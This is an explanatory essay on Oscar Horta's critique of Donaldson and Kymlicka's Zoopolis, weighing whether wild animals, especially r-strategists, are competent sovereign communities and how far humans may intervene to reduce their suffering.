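# Oscar Horta's Critique of Wild Animal Sovereignty in Zoopolis

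## What Zoopolis proposes for wild animals

In their 2011 book *Zoopolis: A Political Theory of Animal Rights*, the Canadian philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that humans should treat wild animals (those that live apart from people) as members of sovereign communities with a right to their own territory. People may help these animals, and sometimes have a duty to, but they may not take control of the animals' lives. Oscar Horta, a moral philosopher at the University of Santiago de Compostela in Spain, thinks this restriction is a mistake. He believes that most wild animals live short lives in which suffering outweighs anything good, and that humans should be prepared to change the natural conditions that cause this.

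Kymlicka became known for his work on multiculturalism and minority rights, and in *Zoopolis* he and Donaldson extend ideas from that field to animals. Horta co-founded the organisation Animal Ethics and writes about the suffering of wild animals and about speciesism, discrimination against beings because they do not belong to a particular species.

Horta met Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka in March 2012, at a conference on their book that Paula Casal and Marisa Iglesias organised at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. The discussion there led to an exchange in the first issue of the journal *Law, Ethics and Philosophy*. Horta contributed *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature* (2013). He wrote that he chose the topic because no other human practice affects as many individuals as the decision about what we owe to animals in nature. The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane also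 wrote a criticism of the book, and *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (2013), by Donaldson and Kymlicka, replied to both critics.

Cochrane (2013) objected in *Cosmozoopolis* that an animal's rights should follow from its own capacities and interests, not from the group it belongs to. On that view, a wild deer has in principle the same right to health care as a pet dog, though what that right requires in practice depends on the circumstances.

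### Basic rights and political status

Donaldson and Kymlicka start from a strong version of animal rights theory, in which every sentient animal, meaning every animal with conscious experiences, has inviolable rights to life and liberty. Because these rights are inviolable, nobody may sacrifice an animal for the greater good of others. Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014), in *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*, state that sentience is enough for these rights, without further abilities such as reasoning. Bailey (2013), in *Zoopolis*, a symposium essay that shares the book's title, explains that this would require an end to farming animals for meat, milk, eggs and fur, and a ban on circuses, zoos, hunting, trapping and invasive experiments.

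Earlier animal rights theorists had gone this far. They had less to say about what should happen afterwards, and usually advised people to look after existing domesticated animals, breed no more of them and leave wild animals alone. Donaldson and Kymlicka find this inadequate. Basic rights specify what people must not do to an animal, but not what relations they should have with it. People will have some relation with animals in any case, because they go on felling trees, diverting rivers and building roads where animals live.

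What people owe an animal depends partly on their relationship with it. Dogs are domesticated wolves, so the two have the same moral status. But people took dogs into human society and bred them to depend on it, so they have obligations to dogs that they do not have to wolves. Political theory already has categories for such obligations, since a state owes different things to its citizens, resident foreigners and other nations. Donaldson and Kymlicka apply those categories to animals.

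In Zoopolis, domesticated animals become citizens. They have a right to live in the society they share with humans, have their interests count towards the public good, receive health care and be protected from predators. Citizenship also brings duties, so people may teach a dog not to bite.

Liminal animals are undomesticated animals that live among humans, such as rats, squirrels, crows and pigeons. They become denizens, residents who are not full members. Humans may not kill them as pests or expel them at will, but do not commit to feeding them or keeping them safe. In GBS Schweiz's *Will Kymlicka on Animal Denizens and Foreigners in the Wilderness*, a 2014 interview, Kymlicka compares them to migrant workers and the Amish, and gives the example of a sparrow in his back yard. If the sparrow were a fellow citizen, it would be entitled to protection from hawks and owls, which people could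 provide only by putting it in some kind of cage. He thinks the sparrow would lose far more from this than it gained.

Wild animals get sovereignty, which in this scheme is the right of their communities to their territory and to live there without human rule.

### The analogy with colonised peoples

Donaldson and Kymlicka model animal sovereignty on the claim of colonised peoples to govern themselves. European colonisers often treated inhabited land as *terra nullius*, land that belongs to no one, and on that basis settled it, drove off the inhabitants and took its resources. Kymlicka told GBS Schweiz that people now treat the lands of wild animals in the same way. Animals that lose one habitat also crowd into another and come into conflict with the animals already there. Among humans, the remedy is to recognise that a people has a right to its territory and to autonomy on it. Donaldson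 and Kymlicka want the same remedy for animals because they think the injustice has the same structure.

In their reply to Cochrane, Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that making governments take the interests of wild animals into account would not be enough, because the people weighing those interests would be the same people who want the land. They also doubt that a universal right to move around the planet, which Cochrane favours, would be worth much to a Spanish hogfish on the Belize barrier reef or a swift fox on the short-grass prairie of Saskatchewan. They argue that each of these animals depends on one particular kind of place and needs a right to that place which overrides the plans of human newcomers.

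Zoopolis would place heavy demands on humans. They would have to stop building, laying roads and extracting resources in wild animal territory. They would also have to keep pollution, including the effects of climate change, from crossing into it, and limit human population growth to what already developed land can sustain. They would owe compensation for harm already done.

Horta clarifies in a footnote that Donaldson and Kymlicka mainly have in mind external sovereignty, the kind a state holds against outsiders. They do not suppose that animals think of themselves as nations or obey a government. They assign sovereignty to a whole habitat, predators and prey together, rather than to each species, because all the animals there need protection from human invasion. In *Political Animals*, an essay that summarises their later book *Animals and the Right to Politics* (2025), they still ask humans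 to withdraw their territorial claims from many of the remote areas where wild animals live, and they liken the resulting relation to international diplomacy.

### The two conditions of sovereignty

For Donaldson and Kymlicka, a community must be competent to qualify for sovereignty. It must have "the ability to respond to the challenges that a community faces" and offer "a social context in which its individual members can grow and flourish" (p. 175). They mean this test to apply to humans and animals alike.

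Donaldson and Kymlicka believe that wild animals can pursue their own good. Bailey illustrates the evidence for this by noting that wild animals find their own food, build their own homes, raise and socialise their young, and navigate long distances without help. What Donaldson and Kymlicka call the stewardship model instead treats animals as passive recipients of whatever humans do to them, good or bad. If animals can pursue their own good, even a well-meaning human manager takes something from them.

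Horta complains that Donaldson and Kymlicka set out the two conditions without saying how well animals must meet the challenges they face, or which kinds of social context would suffice. The complaint is fair, because the whole case for limiting human help rests on wild animals being competent, and readers cannot check whether they are without knowing how competent they must be. Horta builds his paper around the two conditions, arguing first that most animals cannot meet the challenges of life in nature, and then that most do not form communities that could be sovereign.

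### The limits on intervention

Donaldson and Kymlicka's account of sovereignty leaves much room for helping wild animals. Kymlicka told GBS Schweiz that "let them be" fails as a general theory because it would cancel every duty to aid animals, which would be speciesist unless people also gave up every duty to aid humans. The analogy is again with international relations. A government may send doctors to a neighbouring country during an epidemic, and may even be obliged to, without gaining a right to run that country.

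*Zoopolis* permits roughly two kinds of help, which differ in scale. The smaller is the rescue of a particular animal, which Milburn (2016), in *Nonhuman animals and sovereignty*, describes as acceptable as long as the rescuer respects the community and the rights of the other animals affected. Kymlicka gives the example of a hiker who makes a noise to scare off a predator about to strike. The larger is aid to whole communities facing something they cannot handle, such as a natural disaster or a pandemic. Mannino (2015), in *Humanitarian Intervention in Nature*, a review of the book, adds meteor impacts and devastating viruses as reasons for such aid.

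Horta takes the conditions for permissible intervention from page 182 of the book:

1. The intervention must prevent a catastrophe.
2. It must leave the animals able to exercise their sovereignty from then on.
3. It must leave food cycles unaltered. Food cycles are the relations of eating and being eaten, and of scarcity, that regulate wild populations.

This summary fits large-scale aid better than small acts like the hiker's, which prevents no catastrophe but is permissible in Kymlicka's view. In their reply, Donaldson and Kymlicka say an intervention is acceptable if it either leaves the underlying circumstances of wild life unchanged, as single acts of compassion do, or helps restore those circumstances after something has overwhelmed the animals. The difference between the summary and this rule hardly affects the dispute with Horta, which concerns action on whole populations. Under both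 versions, such action should protect food cycles and return wild animals to the way they lived before the emergency.

Donaldson and Kymlicka want to protect food cycles even though hunger and predation kill so many animals. They regard these cycles as part of the setting in which wild animals live and to which they have adapted, not as a sign that a community has broken down. Kymlicka also fears the effects of intervening. He told GBS Schweiz that if people could guarantee a species its food, the animals would breed much faster and affect other species. People would then have to protect those species too, and would end up giving each species its own fenced space and rations, which he calls a zoo.

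### Vaccines, food and contraceptives

Horta uses two cases to show when the limits on intervention apply. In one, a lethal epidemic threatens an animal population and humans vaccinate it. Donaldson and Kymlicka would support this because the vaccine averts a catastrophe, and afterwards the animals go on living, hunting and being hunted as before. Kymlicka gives a similar example, in which a new parasite or bacterium is about to devastate an ecosystem, and calls the vaccine a "one-off" intervention.

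In the other case the threat is mass starvation. Food alone would only postpone it, because well-fed animals have more young and the next generation would starve in greater numbers. Horta therefore imagines that humans supply both food and contraceptives, and he stipulates that they can do so harmlessly. He thinks Donaldson and Kymlicka would still oppose the scheme because it alters the trophic chain, the order of who eats what. Elsewhere in the paper he includes feeding starving animals among the measures they support, so their objection would be to a lasting arrangement in which humans regulate a wild population's food and numbers, rather than to feeding itself.

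Horta quotes no passage in which Donaldson and Kymlicka discuss such a scheme, so this is his inference from their principles. Kymlicka's later remarks support this reading. He told GBS Schweiz that he rejects human management of wild animals "not just on the grounds it is impracticable" but also because it violates their right to live autonomously, and he lists control of reproduction among the things that large-scale help would force on them. He would presumably deny that the scheme could be harmless, since on his view a population whose meals and births depend on human managers has lost something even if every animal is well fed. Horta sees no such loss where the alternative is starvation. The case is a good test because it rules out the worry that help might backfire, which might otherwise explain the whole disagreement, and leaves only the question of whether successful help could still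 wrong the animals that receive it.

### Where Horta agrees

Horta answers that the lives of most wild animals fit Thomas Hobbes's picture of the state of nature in *Leviathan* (1651), in which humans live without a state and in constant danger of violent death. His reason is that most wild animals are r-strategists and die soon after they come into existence. r-strategists, such as most fish and amphibians, have very many offspring and invest little or nothing in each, whereas K-strategists, such as chimpanzees, have few offspring and invest a great deal in each. The terms come from ecology, where *r* is the rate at which a population reproduces and *K* is the carrying capacity of its environment, the number of animals it can support.

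Horta accepts Donaldson and Kymlicka's view that humans have a duty to aid wild animals and disputes only the limits they place on it. He notes that most people assume humans have no reason to help, either because they have no obligation to or because the animals do well enough without them. He thinks *Zoopolis* soundly refutes the first of these claims, and he does not dispute its position on animal exploitation. He expects many readers to find that Donaldson and Kymlicka ask too much of humans, but he thinks they ask too little because they overestimate how well animals do in nature.

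## Whether wild animals can meet the challenges they face

Horta thinks the best way to judge whether wild animals are competent to meet the challenges of nature is to see whether they survive them, so he turns to population dynamics, the study of how animal populations grow and shrink. If a population stays roughly the same size over the generations, on average only one offspring per parent survives to adulthood, and all the others die before then.

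The number that die depends on the species. Mannino, whose argument is similar to Horta's, quotes the writer Fred Hapgood's estimates of how many offspring various animals have in a lifetime. The last column below is based on the assumption that two offspring survive, one to replace each parent.

| Mother | Offspring in her lifetime | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Lioness | 20 | 10% |
| Pigeon | 150 | 1.3% |
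| Mouse | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Trout | 20,000 | 0.01% |
| Cod | 1 million | 0.0002% |
| Oyster | 100 million | 0.000002% |

Most animals are r-strategists, a group in which Horta also includes invertebrates and reptiles, so most animals die young. They starve, get eaten by predators, or die in other ways. These deaths are usually very painful for sentient animals, and such short lives leave almost no time for enjoyment. Horta infers that a typical sentient animal's life contains much more suffering than wellbeing. He also infers that most wild animals are not competent, because the great majority fail to stay alive. He thinks people, including Donaldson and Kymlicka, miss this because they picture healthy adult mammals when they think about the wild.

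### Populations and individuals

Donaldson and Kymlicka write in *Zoopolis* that wild animals are competent "both as individuals and as communities" (p. 175). Horta allows that a population may be competent in the sense that it persists, though some populations die out. But a population of frogs can last for thousands of years while nearly every tadpole in it dies within weeks. Horta thinks the welfare of individuals is what ultimately matters, and Donaldson and Kymlicka would find it hard to disagree, because their own theory gives rights to individual animals and not to species.

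Donaldson and Kymlicka acknowledge that the case for competence is stronger for mammals that have few young and care for them than for the many reptiles and amphibians that lay vast numbers of eggs and leave them (p. 176, quoted by Mannino). They would still respect the sovereignty of all these animals, partly because humans who intervene in nature so often get it wrong. Mannino objects that this treats sovereignty as the safe choice, even though leaving the animals alone could also be a terrible mistake if they are not doing tolerably well. He would assume that wild animals are incompetent until the evidence shows otherwise.

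Survival is a rather crude test of competence, though. If every young trout in a river became better at escaping pike, the river could still feed only a limited number of adults, and on average two young per pair would still survive. The death rate therefore reflects how few adults the river can feed, and is little evidence of how skilled any particular trout is. Horta can reply that this makes things worse, since most of the trout would die however skilled they were.

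### Whether early death means that suffering predominates

Mortality figures alone can't establish that suffering outweighs enjoyment. An invented example shows what else Horta needs. Suppose a pair of animals has *n* offspring, of which two survive, each with a lifetime welfare of *W* (its enjoyment minus its suffering). A share *q* of the others can already feel when they die, and each of these suffers an amount *s*. The rest die before they can feel anything and so add nothing. Total welfare is then:

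2*W* − (*n* − 2)*qs*

Let *n* be 1,000, *W* be 40 and *s* be 1, so that a surviving animal's life is forty times as good as an early death is bad. If 10% of the animals that die early can feel (*q* = 0.1), the total is 80 − 99.8, or −19.8. If 5% can feel (*q* = 0.05), the total is 80 − 49.9, or +30.1. The same number of animals die in both cases. The total is negative when more than about 8% of them can feel.

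The real values could be far from these. Horta would say that *W* may be negative, because adults also suffer from parasites, disease, injuries, hunger and fear. The total would then be negative whatever *q* is. But *q* may be very small. Donaldson and Kymlicka note (p. 176) that most of the eggs never hatch, and an egg that a predator swallows on its first day presumably feels nothing. The oyster has the largest number in the table, but Milburn (2015) suggests in *Rabbits, stoats and the predator problem* that some bivalves, the group that includes oysters, may not be sentient. Horta's conclusion about suffering depends heavily on when in their development fish or frogs begin to feel, but he gives no estimate of this.

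Horta cites a 1995 article by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who proposed a science of animal wellbeing called welfare biology and argued from evolutionary theory that there is probably more suffering than enjoyment in nature. Groff and Ng (2019) corrected a mistake in this argument in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* and found that the corrected model does not show which of the two is greater.

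Ng's model treats enjoyment as a reward for animals that reproduce and suffering as a penalty for those that fail to. Both feelings use up some resource, perhaps energy, and natural selection favours the largest gap between reward and penalty that a fixed amount of the resource allows. If *f* animals fail for each one that succeeds, that amount must cover enjoyment once and suffering *f* times. The gap is largest when the last unit used on a failing animal's suffering produces *f* times as much feeling as the last unit used on enjoyment. Since each extra unit adds less feeling than the one before, each failing animal's suffering gets much less of the resource than the successful animal's enjoyment. So the more animals fail, the less each of them suffers relative to the successful animal's enjoyment.

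Ng recognised this effect in 1995 but wrongly thought that the sheer number of failures would always outweigh it as long as returns diminish. Returns diminish, for example, if the amount of feeling equals the cost raised to some power below 1. If 100 animals fail for each success and the power is 1/3, the successful animal enjoys 10 times as much as one failing animal suffers, so total suffering is 10 times total enjoyment. If the power is 3/4, the successful animal enjoys a million times as much, so total enjoyment is 10,000 times total suffering. The totals are equal when the power is 1/2. More generally, suffering predominates if the square of the function relating cost to feeling also has diminishing returns, but Groff and Ng know of no evidence that it does.

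Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic function, partly because human perception seems to follow one. People can tell a 10-centimetre line from an 11-centimetre line about as easily as a 100-centimetre line from a 110-centimetre line. With this function, a bigger budget for feelings, which might correspond to more intense experience, shifts the balance towards suffering. A higher failure rate can shift it either way.

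The invented example held *s* fixed. If the pair has 2,000 offspring instead of 1,000 and *q* stays at 0.05, the total falls from +30.1 to −19.9. But if each death also hurts half as much, the total stays at about +30. Groff and Ng argue that *s* may well be lower in species with more offspring, so we can't work out the balance from the number of young alone.

Groff and Ng name earlier papers by Horta among the works that relied on Ng, and recommend a more agnostic view of whether nature is good or bad for its animals. In a post about the paper, *How much do wild animals suffer*, Groff stressed that it does not show that enjoyment predominates. The model also assumes that feelings evolved as rewards and penalties. If they evolved to help animals concentrate on threats, for instance, the rate of failure would matter less than how often threats arise. Better data will be hard to get. Groff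 and Ng explain that much research on animal welfare ranks conditions by what animals prefer, which does not show whether a life is good or bad overall. Other researchers use rates of illness and death, which do little to show how bad the deaths are.

All this weakens Horta's claim about competence less than his claim about suffering. In the version of the example where total welfare is positive, about 50 of the offspring are sentient when they die and two survive, so roughly 96% of the animals that ever feel anything still die young. The total is positive only because two good lives outweigh fifty bad deaths, and a theory built on the inviolable rights of individuals can't easily rely on that kind of sum. For most of the sentient offspring to survive, *q* would have to be below about 0.2%.

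### K-strategists

Horta grants that *Zoopolis* is most plausible for some K-strategists, whose lives are not as bad as those of most r-strategists. He makes four points about them:

- They are extremely rare compared with r-strategists.
- Many of them are not social, so they could not form sovereign communities.
- Their interests conflict with those of other animals. Chimpanzees hunt r-strategists, hunt other social K-strategists such as colobus monkeys, and sometimes wage war on each other. K-strategists also share their habitats with r-strategists, and Horta thinks people should not deny help to the r-strategists for the sake of the K-strategists' sovereignty.
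- Most of them die before adulthood too, and they suffer from predation, disease, parasites, injuries and hunger, so there may be ways to improve their lives.

Only the last of these is about competence, and it is weaker than the argument about r-strategists. Mannino is right that a lion cub's chances, at one in ten, are bad. But human communities also lost a large share of their children for most of history, and few people would say that this alone took away their right to govern themselves. High mortality might justify sending medicine without justifying a takeover. The point about shared habitats is a stronger objection, because Donaldson and Kymlicka assign sovereignty to whole habitats, and even if lions and elephants are competent, they share their territory with many animals that are not.

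### Failed states

Horta argues that if *Zoopolis* is right to apply political categories to animals, then most wild animals live in "irretrievably failed states". He uses this claim to challenge the idea that large-scale aid should return animals to the way they lived before an emergency. Aid workers can hope to restore something worth having after an earthquake hits a country, but nearly all the young frogs in a pond are already dying before a drought strikes. Horta concludes that people would have to create good conditions for the animals, since there are no earlier ones to restore. He says the cause lies in the structure of ecosystems, because r-selection results from competition for scarce resources. On this view, the food cycles that Donaldson and Kymlicka want to protect are part of what kills the animals.

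*Zoopolis* already contains an answer. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that people would probably call a human community a failed state if it could not protect its members from starvation and violence. But they count hunger and predation as "defining features of the context" (p. 176) for wild animals, and they think the animals respond to these competently. Mannino replies that if the defining features of a context cause a catastrophe, that counts against the context.

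Milburn tests the same answer with two imaginary places. On Rabbit Isle, a family of stoats lives by eating rabbits. The stoats always have enough to eat but never become so numerous that the rabbits die out. Husbandria is a human country where marauders live by raiding and killing peaceful farmers. The marauders eventually kill nearly every farmer, but there is always another generation, and in that sense the farmers "respond competently" to the raids. The marauders might call the raids a defining feature of life in Husbandria, and the farmers might shrug and agree. Milburn thinks other countries would still have to step in, and can't see why the same reasoning should excuse people from protecting the rabbits.

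Milburn seems right that persistence cannot be enough, for humans or for animals. The comparison between stoats and marauders is less convincing as a case for intervening. Marauders could take up farming, but stoats can't live on grass, so protecting the rabbits would mean finding other food for the stoats and then coping with many more rabbits. Milburn does not want people to police predators. He holds that a stoat is not a moral agent and so cannot violate a rabbit's rights, which means people have no duty to intervene like the one the farmers' rights create in Husbandria.

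### Honduras, Japan and the charge of hypocrisy

In their 2013 reply, Donaldson and Kymlicka accuse Horta and Cochrane of assessing competence in a biased way, by looking at what animals do worse than humans, such as preventing violence and starvation, and ignoring what animals do better. Wild animal communities, they argue, live within their ecological means, while human societies use up their own resources and then take over the territory of wild animals. *Zoopolis* contains a shorter version of this argument, to which Mannino replied that sustaining a population is a great achievement only if the lives in it are good. In his 2016 chapter, Milburn adds that protecting members from violence is a state's primary responsibility, so a good record on sustainability can't make up for failing to protect them.

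Donaldson and Kymlicka also point out that some countries in East Asia have only about a hundredth of the violent crime rate found in parts of Africa and Latin America. Yet nobody would let Japan declare Honduras a failed state and take over its government to make Hondurans safer. The international community reserves intervention for genocide, ethnic cleansing and other massive abuses, partly because powerful states would abuse a looser rule, and partly because people have an interest in following their own way of life, even a more dangerous one. A police state with curfews might have very few murders and still be a bad place to live.

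This is a poor comparison for r-strategists because a far larger share of their young die. The great majority of children in Honduras grow up, while only about one trout in ten thousand does. A human country that lost its children at the trout's rate would surely qualify for emergency help.

Donaldson and Kymlicka make a better argument in a footnote to their reply. They cite a United Nations estimate that 200 million women are missing worldwide, mainly in India and China, because of infanticide, neglect, sex-selective abortion and similar practices. This denies rights on an enormous scale, but nobody proposes to invade either country, because the practices are so embedded in daily life that outsiders could hardly change them by force. Donaldson and Kymlicka ask whether violations are deliberate or avoidable, whether the victims' community would welcome help, and whether outsiders could remove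 the problem without destroying the society. They believe predation fails these tests. The argument shows that a catastrophe does not automatically justify coercion, but not that the community suffering it is competent. It would also leave room for help that worked without force.

Donaldson and Kymlicka pressed the charge of bias further in *Interspecies Politics* (2015). They argued that humans kill billions of animals a year for food, yet nobody thinks human states lose their sovereignty as a result, whereas orcas kill because they have to. Denying orcas sovereignty while upholding it for humans, they wrote, "involves breathtaking hypocrisy".

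Milburn answers that failing at something is different from being a failed state. Every human state fails at something important, and all of them fail animals. But a human state still has control and could use it better, since people can come to see that they are doing wrong. The philosopher Bernd Ladwig replies similarly that people who make the charge of hypocrisy confuse humans' moral failures with animals' inability to act morally. Communities of wild animals never had control over the violence among their members and have no way to get it. This defends the critics against the charge, but it also makes "failed state" an odd name for the condition. A state normally fails by losing control it once had, so Horta's other comparison, with Hobbes's state of nature, fits better.

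Donaldson further objected to Milburn, in private correspondence, that Husbandria involves humans killing humans, while Rabbit Isle involves one species killing another. Milburn replies that many fish eat their own young and male lions kill other males' cubs, and that whether killer and victim belong to the same species should not matter in a theory opposed to speciesism. Donaldson and Kymlicka also say that wild animals are outside the circumstances of justice, meaning they are not in a position to cooperate on fair terms. Milburn thinks this supports his view, since a human community in that position would clearly be a failed state.

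Most of this exchange is about predators, which suits Milburn's example better than Horta's argument. When a tadpole starves or dries out, no predator has killed it, so there is no killing to excuse. The same gap remains in the most recent papers. Donaldson and Kymlicka (2026), in *Scale Political*, argue that many animal communities establish a fairly peaceful and secure group life that their members accept. Cochrane (2026), in *Interspecies Political Scales and the Question of Legitimacy*, doubts this because harm and violence are so routine among animals. Donaldson and Kymlicka use examples such as elephants, sperm whales, wolves and beavers. Even if they are right about all of these, most of the animals Horta is worried about live very differently.

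### What Donaldson and Kymlicka concede

Donaldson and Kymlicka concede much of Horta's point about r-strategists. In a footnote to their 2013 reply, they accept that many wild animals, and r-strategists in particular, have little chance of a meaningfully autonomous and flourishing life in nature, and they thank him for insisting on the "raw deal" these animals get. In another note, they agree that an interest in self-determination is more plausible for social K-strategists.

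Kymlicka went further in the interview with GBS Schweiz, saying that for r-strategists there is a case for speaking of an ongoing moral tragedy and a chronically failed state, and that "our principled argument for rights of sovereignty is weak" for such species. The argument from competence therefore applies to only a small minority of wild animals.

One reason Donaldson and Kymlicka still have for keeping people out of r-strategists' habitats is to protect the animals from humans. They argue that even if it would have been better for some animals never to exist, it does not follow that those already alive are better off dead, and bulldozers and chemical spills still harm them. This is a good reason to prevent such harm, but not to keep out people who bring food or medicine.

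Their other reason is Kymlicka's worry that one intervention leads to another. If people changed frogs so that they no longer had hundreds of tadpoles, the fish, birds and mammals that eat tadpoles would need other food, and providing it would come at the expense of animals that can benefit from sovereignty. He calls this a pragmatic argument, and it may be a strong one. But accepting it means leaving the tadpoles to die partly for the sake of the animals that eat them, and Horta denies that the sovereignty of the few animals that do well can justify those deaths.

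## Whether wild animals form political communities

According to *Zoopolis*, sovereignty requires a social context in which individuals can flourish, as well as the ability to cope well with life in nature. Horta takes this context to mean a political community, which he thinks needs somebody to make decisions for it. The whole group may decide together, or a few members with authority may decide for the rest. Some members may take no part, as human infants take no part in government. But if nobody makes decisions about the life of the group, Horta finds it hard to see how it could be sovereign.

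Horta accepts that some animals form political communities, since they live in structured societies whose leaders decide where to migrate, or whether to fight or flee. He would still support large-scale intervention to help them, because of how badly they fare. Many other animals, both K-strategists and r-strategists, live alone or in groups that make no political decisions. Parents that care for their young form a family, but the communities *Zoopolis* describes are more like nations. Horta allows a possible exception for eusocial animals such as ants, bees and some shrimps, which live in colonies where only a few members breed.

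Horta does not explain what makes a decision political, and political decisions are hard to distinguish from other group behavior. A shoal fleeing a predator can turn together without any single fish leading it. Since Horta accepts that a group can decide collectively, he needs a way to distinguish the shoal's turn from a herd's choice of route. His main point still holds, because a great many animals, such as tadpoles in a pond, do nothing that looks like deciding together.

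### What ecologists mean by a community

Horta says that "community" means something different in politics than in ecology. Ecologists use the word for all the organisms that live and interact in one place, so in that sense the frogs, fish and insects of a pond form a community whether or not anybody leads it. A political community, he suggests, is a group of interacting individuals with some cohesion, common aims and some collaboration or mutual support. To see whether the animals in a habitat fit this description, he goes through the kinds of relation that ecologists distinguish.

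| Relation | Effect on the two sides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mutualism | Both benefit | Coyotes and badgers hunt together |
| Commensalism | One benefits and the other neither gains nor loses | Elephants clear vegetation and so open paths for other animals |
| Amensalism | One suffers harm and the other neither gains nor loses | An elephant on its way to water treads on a nest |
| Antagonism | One benefits by harming the other | Chimpanzees eat colobus monkeys |
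| Competition | Both lose | Lions and hyenas fight over a carcass |

Only mutualism comes close to mutual support, and Horta thinks most relations in nature are of the other four kinds. He writes that these relations don't form a community any more than those between warring armies do. In a footnote, he allows that a community can include violence, as long as it doesn't consist only of violence.

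Antagonism alone causes a great many deaths. Cormier and Rossi (2016), in *The Problem of Predation in Zoopolis*, cite an estimate that 73,000 to 86,000 young Thomson's gazelles join the Serengeti population each year and that predators kill 51% to 82% of that number. Chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania kill 15% to 35% of the red colobus monkeys there each year.

Donaldson and Kymlicka instead emphasize how animals in the same habitats benefit one another. Vultures and hyenas clear away corpses that would otherwise spread disease, and many animals pollinate plants, scatter seeds or filter water that others need. Horta gives no figures to show that such benefits are the exception. But a vulture that eats a dead antelope is not cooperating with the living antelopes, even though they benefit. These examples show that animals depend on one another, but not that they share aims and collaborate, as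 Horta requires of a political community.

### Starting from the purpose of sovereignty

Donaldson and Kymlicka do not claim that a habitat is a natural community. They think Horta has "put the cart before the horse" by asking first which communities exist and then whether any should be sovereign. They would ask first what purpose sovereignty serves, and then who must hold it to serve that purpose. Among humans, too, people often create a state so that it can exercise sovereignty, rather than grant sovereignty to an existing one.

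Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that sovereignty protects a way of life tied to a particular territory against conquest, colonisation, displacement and alien rule. On this view, a coral reef, an island or a watershed is a suitable holder of sovereignty because all the animals living there need it. Herons eat frogs, but both lose their home if a developer drains the marsh. Donaldson and Kymlicka add that human citizens need not share aims either. A recluse still belongs to a state, citizens quarrel over business and sexual partners, and some states contain ethnic or religious groups that barely tolerate one another.

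This comparison deals with Horta's demand for common aims but not with his demand for decision-makers, since the recluse lives under laws that somebody has made. Donaldson and Kymlicka can reply that a purely protective right does not require its holder to decide anything. A baby has a right not to be harmed, and other people enforce it. In the same way, humans could keep developers out of a marsh even if the animals there have no government. This seems right as a defence of protecting habitats from human invasion.

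But Donaldson and Kymlicka also use sovereignty to limit help, and their stated purpose gives less support to this use. Milburn points out that sovereignty can allow even day-to-day aid, as long as people design the aid so that it doesn't become a cover for settlement or conquest. Donaldson and Kymlicka could answer that anyone who manages a population's food and births is imposing alien rule. That is plausible for a wolf pack, which runs its own affairs, but less so for a pond where nobody decides anything, because it is hard to say whose rule the humans would be replacing.

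Donaldson and Kymlicka concede that self-determination best fits social K-strategists, which makes this problem worse. They describe self-determination as an animal's interest in directing its own life, taking risks and making its own choices. A solitary leopard might have that interest too, but the interest would be a reason to respect the leopard's own freedom whether or not the leopard belonged to a sovereign community.

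Milburn also doubts that territory matters to animals as it does to people. A European hedgehog would do equally well in a suitable habitat in Britain or Canada, whereas an English person who wants to live in England would not accept a perfect copy of it elsewhere. This argument is stronger for hedgehogs than for animals such as elephants, whose societies rely on older members' knowledge of a particular landscape. Displacement can still harm hedgehogs, because people who take over a habitat rarely provide an equally good one.

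### Habitat and future animals

If sovereignty protects habitats, the quality of life in those habitats matters. Horta reads *Zoopolis* as claiming that losing wilderness is bad for animals partly because fewer of them can then exist. He agrees that destroying a habitat harms the animals it kills or makes worse off. But the remaining animals are not worse off because there are fewer of them, and it is highly controversial whether failing to create happy beings is wrong. Horta thinks it much less controversial that people should not create beings whose lives they expect to be bad. If most wild lives are bad, preserving a habitat leads to more bad lives.

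Conservationists have another reason to protect a marsh. Sandler and Palmer (2025) observe in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering* that conservation has historically focused on species, ecological communities and natural processes rather than individual animals. Donaldson and Kymlicka can't rely on this reason, because their theory rests on the rights of individuals.

They rely instead on their distinction between an animal that would have been better off never existing and one that is better off dead. This distinction is a good argument against destroying habitats to reduce suffering, but Horta does not propose doing that.

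Donaldson and Kymlicka's distinction does not settle what to think about future animals. Suppose that 1,000 tadpoles hatch in a pond every spring, and that nearly all of them die within weeks. Draining the pond harms the tadpoles alive at the time, but it also prevents another 50,000 from existing over the next fifty years. The distinction explains what is wrong with killing the first 1,000, but gives no reason to regret the absence of the 50,000 or to be glad of it.

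Donaldson and Kymlicka could reply that frogs, not the people who leave a pond alone, create tadpoles, and that nobody may violate the rights of living animals to prevent future births. That reply would cover existing ponds, but not new ones. *Political Animals* proposes that humans expand and connect the areas where wild animals live, partly as restitution for ongoing injustice. More habitat would mean more r-strategists, and people could decide not to create that habitat without killing any living animal. Horta's argument therefore applies more directly to this proposal than to anything in the 2013 exchange, though it still depends on his claim that suffering predominates, which the evidence leaves uncertain.

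### Predators and prey under one sovereign

Cormier and Rossi challenge the idea that a whole habitat should hold sovereignty. They assume for the sake of argument that wild animals are competent, and that sovereignty is meant to protect self-determination as a means to flourishing. But a lion that kills a gazelle ends the gazelle's self-determination, so they ask why a gazelle's interests would be safest in a community that includes lions.

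A human group in the gazelles' position could secede and form a state without its killers. Gazelles can't do that, but humans could in principle do something similar for them by moving predators and prey into separate sanctuaries and feeding the predators artificially produced meat. This would destroy the sovereignty of the original habitat. Cormier and Rossi reply that if sovereignty is only a tool, people may give it up when something else serves its purpose better.

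They also consider the objection that a lion has a right to life and must kill to survive. They compare the lion to a patient who needs a series of organ transplants and can get the organs only by killing people. Nobody would call it unjust to stop the patient. The lion, unlike the patient, is not to blame, but people may also stop a sleepwalker who is waving a knife, so the lion's innocence does not make it unjust to stop it. The lion also would not starve in the sanctuaries.

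Donaldson and Kymlicka can resist this argument if they hold, as in their reply to Horta, that sovereignty serves to protect animals from outside invaders. Lions are not that kind of threat to gazelles, so both can share one sovereign habitat. But a right with this purpose gives little reason to turn away outsiders who come to help. A broader purpose, protecting self-determination in general, may give such a reason. Predators and starvation threaten self-determination too, however, as human managers do, so the broader purpose would not justify putting predators and prey together.

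Cormier and Rossi do not want anyone to build these sanctuaries now. They accept a general policy of non-intervention because people lack the knowledge and resources to intervene well and could easily cause greater harm. They disagree with Donaldson and Kymlicka about whether that policy should continue if people learned how to do better. Sanctuaries would also do little for most of the animals Horta has in mind. Most young trout, for example, would die even in a river without pike.

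### Protectorates

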